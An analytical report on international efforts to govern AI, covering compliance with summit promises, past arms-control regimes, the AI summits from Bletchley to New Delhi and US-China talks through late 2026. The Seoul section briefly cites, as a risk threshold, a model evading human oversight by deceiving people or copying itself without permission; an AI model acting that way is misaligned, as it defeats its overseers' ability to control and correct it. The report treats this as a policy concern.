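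Kirton reports that G7 members have kept their promises on AI unusually well, at an average of 92 per cent. This average rests on only four assessments, and one of them covers the 2019 promise in the table, which would be hard to break because it only commits members to explore ways to advance their work. An earlier study, *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic 2000), tried to correct for this problem by also rating how ambitious each promise was. It classed wording such as "We will continue to" as maintaining the status quo.

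The G7's record on climate change also suggests that easy promises raise the score. Members scored 72.5 per cent on promises related to the UN climate convention but 56 per cent on climate finance, according to the Global Governance Program. The gap was wider among G20 members, who scored 75.5 per cent on the convention and 47.5 per cent on the Green Climate Fund, which requires actual payments.

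Political scientists have raised the same objection about treaties. In the 1990s several scholars observed that governments mostly complied with international agreements although hardly anyone punished violations. They concluded that most breaches came from unclear wording or a lack of money and skill, and that help and openness would work better than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that governments comply because they choose undemanding agreements. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less after budget cuts but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

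They illustrate the point with two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more if only the other did. The only deterrent to cheating is that the other country would raise its tariff again for some time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so the punishment has to last longer. In their example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation can protect a cut of no more than about 37 per cent.

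The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but the reasoning applies to compute. Governments would probably comply well with an agreement that only required them to notify each other of large training runs. That record would be almost no evidence of whether they would obey a cap that stopped their leading companies from training the next model. Ending the agreement might also be a poor punishment for breaking it, because the violator might already have the forbidden model by then.

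### Regimes that diplomats and experts built

Some regimes demand a great deal, and governments built three of the best known mainly without summits. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty goes back to an Irish proposal of 1958. Diplomats negotiated most of the text in a Geneva committee that began meeting in 1962 under American and Soviet co-chairmen. After the treaty took effect in 1970, officials in Vienna spent most of a year on a standard inspection agreement, which limited the time inspectors could spend at each kind of plant.

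But the Geneva talks had stalled for years over an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO allies, including West Germany, would jointly operate. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed the fleet. Some American officials were devoted to the plan, and it lapsed only when President Lyndon Johnson stopped pursuing it. His secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister then agreed on the treaty's central wording in the autumn of 1966.

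The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, drove the negotiations, and scientists supplied the case for each new limit. The first version only halved the use of the main chemicals, but it allowed members to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. A two-thirds vote is enough, and it binds every member without a new round of ratifications. In 1990 members used this rule to turn the halving into a complete ban. A compute threshold would need frequent changes as algorithms improve, so a similar rule would be valuable, though neither the United States nor China is likely to accept being outvoted. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that have not joined, much as the MIRI draft would restrict the sale of chips.

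Leaders intervened twice in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1987 part of Ronald Reagan's cabinet tried to weaken the American position, and Reagan sided with his negotiators. In 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on reducing hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced the banned chemicals but warm the climate. In 2016 ministers and officials meeting in Kigali completed the amendment requiring those reductions. It helped throughout that the large chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. AI companies have no comparable substitute to sell in place of larger models.

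The Chemical Weapons Convention took longest. Diplomats in Geneva completed it in 1992 after more than a decade of work, during which governments and chemical companies held trial inspections at factories to learn how much an inspector could see without exposing trade secrets. Here too a president removed a major obstacle. The United States had wanted to keep 2 per cent of its chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined, but in May 1991 George H. W. Bush gave up that demand, along with the right to use such weapons in retaliation. By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes.

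Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country at short notice. The governing council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. This right is much stronger than the one in the MIRI draft, which lets either great power block an inspection. Yet in the convention's first 25 years no government made such a demand, even though Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Governments seem to have feared a fruitless search or an inspection of their own sites in return. Even a strong right of inspection depends on someone with political authority being willing to use it.

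### How promises come undone

A leader may sign an agreement and fail to get it accepted at home. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna in June 1979, after almost seven years of negotiation over limits on long-range missiles and bombers. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter then asked the senators to put it aside, and they never voted on it. Both governments stayed more or less within the limits even though the treaty had no legal force, because neither wanted to pay for a faster arms race. In 1986, Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe them.

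A leader's successor can also withdraw from an agreement. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, which foreign ministers negotiated, Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and close inspection by the IAEA, and other countries lifted sanctions. Obama treated the deal as a political commitment that needed no vote in the Senate. A treaty would have needed 67 of the 100 senators in favour, which he was very unlikely to get. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against the deal, two short of the number they needed. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year.

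The Paris Agreement, which Obama had also joined without the Senate, had exit rules that delayed Trump's first withdrawal. No country could give notice in the first three years, and the notice then took a year to run, so the United States did not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. Joe Biden rejoined within months. When Trump withdrew again in January 2025, only the one-year notice applied. The agreement continues with its other members, although the United States had done the most to shape it.

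Senate approval, which the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement lacked, did not keep the United States in the INF Treaty, Reagan and Gorbachev's ban on medium-range missiles. The Senate approved the treaty in 1988 by 93 votes to 5. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and said that American launchers in Romania broke the treaty. Inspections might have helped to settle the dispute, but they had ended in 2001 because the treaty provided for only 13 years of them. Officials met several times without resolving it. Trump gave six months' notice in February 2019 and withdrew the United States in August without a Senate vote.

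Some promises fail because of a dispute over an unrelated issue. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior military commanders, a regular meeting of defence officials and another on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime. None of these channels had failed, and the danger of a collision at sea had risen. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Senior military contacts did not resume until Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in California in November 2023. The defence officials met in January 2024 and the maritime group in April.

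Both closing and reopening these channels required Xi's authority. Suspending talks is an easy and visible way for a Chinese leader to protest, and it does little harm as long as no accident happens. Beijing did it again in July 2024, when it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Russia used the same method in October 2016, when Vladimir Putin suspended an agreement to dispose of surplus plutonium and demanded, among other things, that the United States lift its sanctions. Governments could also suspend an incident channel for AI, and they would be most tempted to do so during a crisis, when they needed it most.

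### Treaties and presidential pledges

Ratified treaties may still usually last longer than other agreements, even if some do not. American law offers two main routes to a binding international agreement. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while a congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary law passed by a simple majority in each house. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko followed 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, using a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. He counted an agreement as still in force for as long as it appeared in the government's yearly list of treaties in force.

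Treaties survived longer, even after Nyarko allowed for other influences, such as which president had concluded them. He attributes the difference to the political effort that Senate approval takes. A president who spends months winning over 67 senators shows foreign governments that the promise is serious.

Koremenos (2019) replied in "Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment" that an agreement can end because it has done its job. The START treaty of 1991 expired as planned in 2009, after the United States and Russia had made deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals. It was no less serious than a routine agreement that remains in force only because no one has ended it. Presidents may also send the Senate only agreements that both political parties already support. In that case, making a disputed pledge a treaty would not by itself make it durable.

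The comparison also leaves out promises that are not legally binding, which are the kind leaders most often make at summits. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that such agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. There is no similar count of how long nonbinding agreements last. A limit without legal force can hold for years while it suits both sides, as SALT II did, or end quickly after an election, as the Iran deal did.

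Whether a government can reverse what it has done probably matters as much. Ukraine could not recover the uranium it had given up, whatever its later governments thought of the bargain, and a country that has destroyed its chemical weapons needs time and money to make new ones. A cap on training is much easier to reverse because the chips would still be in the data centres, and a president who ignored the cap could start a forbidden training run within days.

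## The international AI summits and what they produced

No AI summit has yet produced a cap on training. Four countries hosted large international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, and none of the main texts limits training in FLOP, chips or any other unit that an inspector could count.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main texts | Limits or thresholds | Level of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
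| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None | Statement |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China | A plan to propose risk thresholds | Statement, and a standing body (a network of institutes) |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | None | Statement |
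| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the United States and China | None | Statement |

The United States and China both endorsed the texts from the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits, but those texts are only statements. China did not sign in Seoul, where governments went further.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the most serious dangers of AI. Few other heads of government came, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only one from the G7. The United States sent its vice-president, Kamala Harris, and China sent a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui.

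*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The governments that endorsed it promised to study the dangers together and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country. The declaration does not mention computing power. Two days before the summit, Joe Biden introduced a compute threshold in American law by ordering developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The approaching summit may have hurried him. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

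On the second day Sunak brought together a smaller group to discuss testing new models for dangerous abilities. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies or divisions, but not China. Britain also set up the first AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science, according to a government statement published by the UK Parliament.

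The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired the leaders' session by video, and ministers met in person the next day, as China Daily reported. The organisers had planned to ask some participants how they were keeping their Bletchley promises, according to the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

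The ministers went further than the leaders by planning to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in Paris, according to their statement in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The governments meant to define the threshold by what a model could do, not by the compute used to train it. Their examples were helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Such a threshold measures danger more directly than FLOP does. But nobody can apply it until there is at least a partly trained model to test, whereas a government can forbid a training run above a certain size before it starts. Governments could use both, with a FLOP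 threshold to determine which models need testing.

By the Paris summit, Sunak had lost an election, the South Korean parliament had impeached Yoon, and Trump had replaced Biden. The Paris statement praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul but proposed no thresholds. The change of leaders probably explains only part of this, since the ministers had called the proposals an "ambition" and had not said who would write them.

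### Paris and New Delhi

French president Emmanuel Macron and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit. The organisers hoped it would raise investment in European AI, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), and Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private projects in France. American vice-president JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", as Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR.

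The statement favoured AI that is accessible, transparent, safe and sustainable. A note at the top, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. An agreement to limit training would also have to cover military data centres, so the summits have left out some of the sites that would be hardest to inspect.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Washington gave no formal reason, though Vance had warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this in a letter five months later. The Law Gazette noted that the two governments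 seemed to have opposite complaints, since Britain said it wanted more substance while the United States wanted less regulation.

Downing Street denied following the United States in refusing to sign the Paris text, and it did sign separate agreements there on sustainability and cybersecurity. But its explanation looks incomplete, because Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. That declaration contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk", and on security it recommends voluntary measures led by industry (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Britain's objections to the Paris text apply at least as well to this one, but the United States also signed in New Delhi, so Britain did not have to choose between its main ally and the other governments. A British trade body had welcomed the refusal in Paris partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with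 the United States.

More leaders came to New Delhi than to Bletchley Park. They included Modi, the presidents of Brazil, Switzerland and Estonia, and the Finnish prime minister. Britain sent its deputy prime minister, David Lammy. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements at the close, and the number grew to 92 on the ministry's list.

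The New Delhi declaration touches on computing power, but aims to make it more widely available. The governments agreed that AI resources should be cheaper and easier to get, and took note of a voluntary charter on access to them. AI companies separately made voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models better in neglected languages. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He said that people in the corridors discussed loss of control and national security more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

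Investment dominated the rest of the week. An Indian minister said he expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years. The two largest pledges that Nolan lists, from the Indian companies Reliance and Adani, total $210 billion, but Reliance will spend its share over seven years and Adani by 2035. If the minister was counting them in full, much of the money will come later than he suggested. Still, a host trying to attract data centres has little reason to add a training cap to the agenda.

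Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that. In February 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said that Geneva would concentrate on international law and on building commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The plan sounded less ambitious by August, when the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) named two priorities, prosperity for all and trustworthy use of AI, and did not mention international law. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of the preparations. Dozens of governments share CERN's very expensive machines, so her experience may be useful if governments ever discuss sharing compute.

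### The Seoul commitments and the institute network

The promise closest to a limit on training came from sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Seoul, they agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out the thresholds at which they would consider risks intolerable. They would "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The law firm Freshfields adds that they were to publish details of the thresholds before the Paris summit.

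Publishing a framework by a certain date is a defined obligation, though companies rather than governments took it on. The promise to stop is much less definite. Each company chooses its own thresholds, can rewrite them later, and judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and no outsider has the right to check.

More companies had joined by February 2025, for a total of 20. At the end of that year METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. None of the Chinese signatories, which included Zhipu AI, was on its list. Their signatures were still unusual, because the Chinese government had signed nothing in Seoul.

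Since January 2026, California law has required any developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law uses a compute threshold to determine who must report, much as Biden's order did. It does not tell companies where to set their risk thresholds, and they can change a framework if they publish the change and their reasons. The law therefore makes the Seoul promise to publish a framework enforceable, but leaves the promise not to build a dangerous model to the companies' judgement.

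The federal government chose a voluntary approach. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release and expressly rules out any licensing. Training would already be over by then, and the order gives officials no power to stop a release if they find something alarming.

The network of safety institutes also began in Seoul. The leaders said they wanted to link their institutes so that they could share tests, report incidents and exchange information about models. Representatives of nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco in November 2024, and the institutes later tested several models together. As the politics around them changed, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name that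 June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The work continued under the new names. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the executive order a month later gave the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the access the order offers will be connected to the institute's tests.

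The network of institutes may be the most useful result of the summits for a future agreement on training. Leaders could build on it as the G20 built the Financial Stability Board on an older forum. The institutes have staff who can evaluate models and know their foreign counterparts. But they test finished models and have no experience counting chips or measuring training runs. China also does not belong to the network.

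### The G7, the United Nations and China's new organisation

The G7 started its own work on AI at Hiroshima in 2023. The Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and since 2025 companies have been able to report publicly on how they follow it. G7 officials updated the reporting form around a ministers' meeting in May 2026. A month later the leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian but did not mention the process in any of their texts, according to Tanner and colleagues. Reporting can continue without the leaders because officials and companies do the work, but reluctant companies will be harder to persuade if no president or prime minister seems to care.

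At Évian the leaders also discussed regulation and infrastructure over lunch with executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Governments need some of the executives' knowledge, since few officials could say how a cap would affect the next model. But the companies would bear much of the cost of a cap, and no comparable group spoke for those who would benefit from one. The most concrete commitments concerned children, a subject on which companies and governments have little reason to disagree, and included coordinated action against AI-generated images of sexual abuse.

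The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and the United States sent a White House adviser. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that broad summits avoid training limits because most governments have no large models to limit and want more compute than they have.

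The UN's scientific panel presented its first report at the Dialogue. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. That reasoning would support a precautionary limit on training, but the panel does not recommend policies. Its mandate lasts three years, and the Dialogue is so far due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

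China has meanwhile been building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. That autumn, Xi Jinping told Asian and Pacific leaders that it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", Dawn reported. The 29 signatories of its founding agreement include no Western states and few African ones. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion, held under rules of anonymity, whose participants thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments.

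That may be too harsh, since the organisation has barely begun and, as a permanent body in Shanghai, would at least outlast any single summit. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way for countries to develop AI together, so it seems unlikely to propose a cap. It could also make a cap harder to agree on if the United States comes to see every international rule on AI as a Chinese project. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which secures supplies of chips and minerals for its partners. Some participants feared that the two organisations would deepen the division between the powers.

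### Are broad summits worth holding?

The best argument for the summits is the shared evidence they produced. Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Report, which governments from several camps accepted as a common account of what AI can do and how it might go wrong. The UN panel covers many of the same risks. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. But the panel's members come from every region, and negotiators on training limits would save a great deal of time if they did not first have to argue over whether the danger exists.

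Broad summits also give a voice to countries without leading AI companies. Bengio told Nolan that he did not want two hegemons to each control part of the world. A training limit negotiated only between Washington and Beijing could make that outcome more likely, because it might freeze their lead over everyone else. Parmelin urged smaller countries to organise for this reason.

They would have some bargaining power, because the Netherlands and South Korea make machines and memory that AI chips depend on, and any country with a power station could host a hidden data centre. They could accept limits in return for supervised access to compute, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with nuclear energy to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The New Delhi declaration calls for the access but offers nothing in return. Taiwan, despite its importance to chip-making, endorsed none of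 the four summits' main texts, and China's presence makes that hard to change.

The wording of the summit declarations became milder as more governments signed them, from "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley to "potential security aspects" in New Delhi. A text that 90 governments can sign will rarely contain anything that one of them dislikes, but the number of signatories cannot be the whole explanation. China and the United States both accepted the stronger language in 2023, and 27 countries backed the most specific text of the series, the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds. The bigger changes were in the host's purpose and the American position. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology.

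The Nuclear Security Summits got around the same difficulty by letting smaller groups sign stronger pledges and report on them at the next meeting. The AI summits have copied only part of this. The companies in Seoul and the countries in the institute network went ahead without waiting for everyone, but each new host has started again with new themes and platforms, and no permanent secretariat follows up on the old ones. The organizers of the Geneva summit could, with little effort, ask governments to report on their promises from Seoul, and they would not need everyone's consent to publish the answers.

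Even a better-organised series of summits could not settle a limit on training without cooperation between the United States and China. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial in September 2026 unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents with openly released models.

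## Talks on AI between the American and Chinese presidents

The presidents of the United States and China met six times between November 2023 and November 2026. AI came up at most of these meetings, but no published text from any of them limits compute or training. The presidents agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue between officials, a plan for an incident channel and, according to one American account, a rule about war. They left the details to officials, who have settled few of them so far.

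### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Press reports had predicted a joint pledge not to use AI to control nuclear weapons, but the presidents agreed only that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials took six months to arrange the first session, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation, was a specialist in the United States rather than in technology, and ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments published separate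 accounts and no joint text. In August Beijing said that a second round would follow at an appropriate time, but none had taken place when Biden left office.

China may have chosen Yang deliberately. If Beijing saw the talks mainly as a chance to object to chip controls, a diplomat who knew Washington was the right person to send. Either way, the delegations could not have made much progress on technical questions, because the Chinese side had not come to discuss them.

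Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear pledge a year late, in Lima in November 2024. According to *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, in the Slovak daily Pravda, the White House said both leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons and had stressed that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly. *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, reports that the Chinese government repeated the point in its own readout, and that the officials in Geneva do not seem to have discussed nuclear decisions.

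The presidents had therefore agreed to something that the AI talks had apparently not prepared. Beijing had halted official talks on nuclear arms control four months earlier, so Xi himself probably had to authorize even one sentence on the subject. But neither side gave up much by agreeing to it. American policy already required a human to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and China had no evident plan to hand that decision to a machine. Neither government explained how the other could check its compliance, and Pravda noted at the time that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

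### Busan and Beijing

Donald Trump's first meeting with Xi after his return to office produced no agreement on AI. They talked for about an hour and 40 minutes in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi* describes deals on soybeans, fentanyl and rare earths and does not mention AI. The Chinese readout listed AI among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, alongside money laundering and infectious diseases.

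The next meeting, in Beijing in May 2026, revived the dialogue that had lapsed after Geneva, but only China's foreign ministry publicised this. The White House issued a fact sheet on 17 May. The Telegraph India's summary of it, *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal*, lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar difference in the readouts as a whole, with Washington publicising deals and Beijing a doctrine, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

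That month, Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the United States would write its own best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". But two months later, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times.

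Both stories were useful at home, since a government can defend talks with a rival more easily if it seems to enter them from strength. But they are a poor basis for a limit on training, because a government that believes it is winning has little reason to accept one unless it also fears what the winner might build.

### Why the Treasury took charge

Bessent led the American preparations for the September summit in Washington, although the Treasury neither regulates AI nor decides which chips China may buy. He already had a working relationship with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng from the trade talks. His department had also begun to treat AI as a danger to banks, and by May was making sure the 11 largest in America fixed weaknesses in their software.

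On Sunday 20 September, four days before the presidents met, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer held trade consultations with He in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI, after several on trade. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel that weekend. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reports that China's commerce ministry later confirmed that its senior trade negotiators had not discussed AI with the United States before these talks.

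The delegations in New York were better matched than those in Geneva, but this time both consisted of trade officials. They had the standing to get an agreement approved quickly and could link AI to tariffs, but they were less suited to deciding what counts as an AI incident. The arrangement also ties the AI talks to the trade truce, which the governments extended in September only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for AI will also be fighting over tariffs.

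### The September readouts compared

The White House published its list of results late on Friday 25 September, and Beijing published its own on Saturday. The lists' passages on AI are almost the same. The table compares the American wording, as The Korea Times quotes it, with the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | American list | Chinese list |
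|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
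| Limits on compute or training | None | None |

Officials had evidently drafted the passage together, and they seem to have coordinated other wording too. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing meeting based the new relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, both lists contained the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

The governments openly disagreed only about what to call AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which neither accepts the term nor contradicts Trump, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Chinese officials have continued to write "AI".

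The difference in terms is harmless for now, because Trump uses his for all AI, but it could matter in a more precise agreement. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and none of the accidents that a hotline might handle in 2026 would involve such a system. If the two governments ever promised to report "SI incidents", they would first have to agree that the phrase covers existing systems.

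The dates are also vague. "By November" could mean before the month began, while "in November" could mean any day until the 30th. Both lists refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments presumably counted the New York talks as the first. The Korea Times took the November date to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, in which case that meeting itself met the deadline.

Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. This is hard to settle because the two governments would often disagree about who had caused an incident. In November Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and called the models dangerous. If a Chinese official used the channel to report that such a model was out of control, the report might serve as evidence for that accusation. The channel will be useful only if giving a warning harms a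 government less than staying silent, and officials have not explained how they plan to ensure that.

### What officials had done by late November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American group that promotes ties between the two countries. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the work had begun "at President Trump's direction". He also expected the governments to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

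Comparing test methods would take the dialogue beyond a general discussion of risks and benefits, but Bessent is the only source for this plan, which appears on neither September list. It would also deal with finished models rather than training. Governments that agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities could later agree on which abilities are intolerable, as ministers had hoped to do after the Seoul summit.

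Bessent used the future tense for the exchange of methods and said that the governments "are establishing" the channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working. Nine days later it was still unclear what the channel would cover and how it would operate, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The newspaper describes an agreement "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, which is weaker than the September wording, and mentions no session of the dialogue in November. Officials may have met privately, but there is no public evidence that the dialogue has met since September or that anyone could yet use the channel.

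Two months is a short time for rivals to set up a secure line. The trade talks also moved slowly. The presidents chartered the Board of Trade in May, the White House called it operational in September, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November. If the AI dialogue moved at the same pace, it would hold its first formal session in the spring of 2027.

The two countries' armed forces held separate talks on 2 and 3 November, when a new working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington, according to *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* on the Ukrainian site UA.News. Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army led the Chinese side. In its reported statement, the Pentagon said that they had discussed ways to exchange information promptly, but it gave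 no details of any agreement and did not mention AI.

The Treasury was planning a communication line for AI incidents while the Pentagon was planning better lines for military incidents. If an AI system caused a clash between ships or aircraft, both departments would have grounds to handle it. Officials may have agreed privately which channel to use first. If not, they would have to decide during the emergency.

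### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule about AI in war. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reports.

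An attack could satisfy the second rule but break the first. If an officer orders an attack and a thousand drones then choose their own targets, a human has launched the operation, but the drones have made military decisions without human involvement. A commander could also satisfy the second rule by starting many small operations, none of them "major". TechRadar notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

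The evidence for the understanding is Bessent's account. According to a Xinhua report in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report does not mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*, from the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg, adds that Bessent did not make clear whether the governments had written anything down or scheduled further talks.

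Trump partly supported Bessent's account. At the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", as Frudd (2026) reports in The Epoch Times, but the words Frudd quotes do not mention military decisions. Bessent had travelled to Shenzhen with the president and had no obvious reason to invent an agreement. The most likely explanation may be that Xi repeated his usual statement about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent described the exchange in more specific terms than the two men had used. It is also possible that they discussed weapons in detail and that China prefers not to say so.

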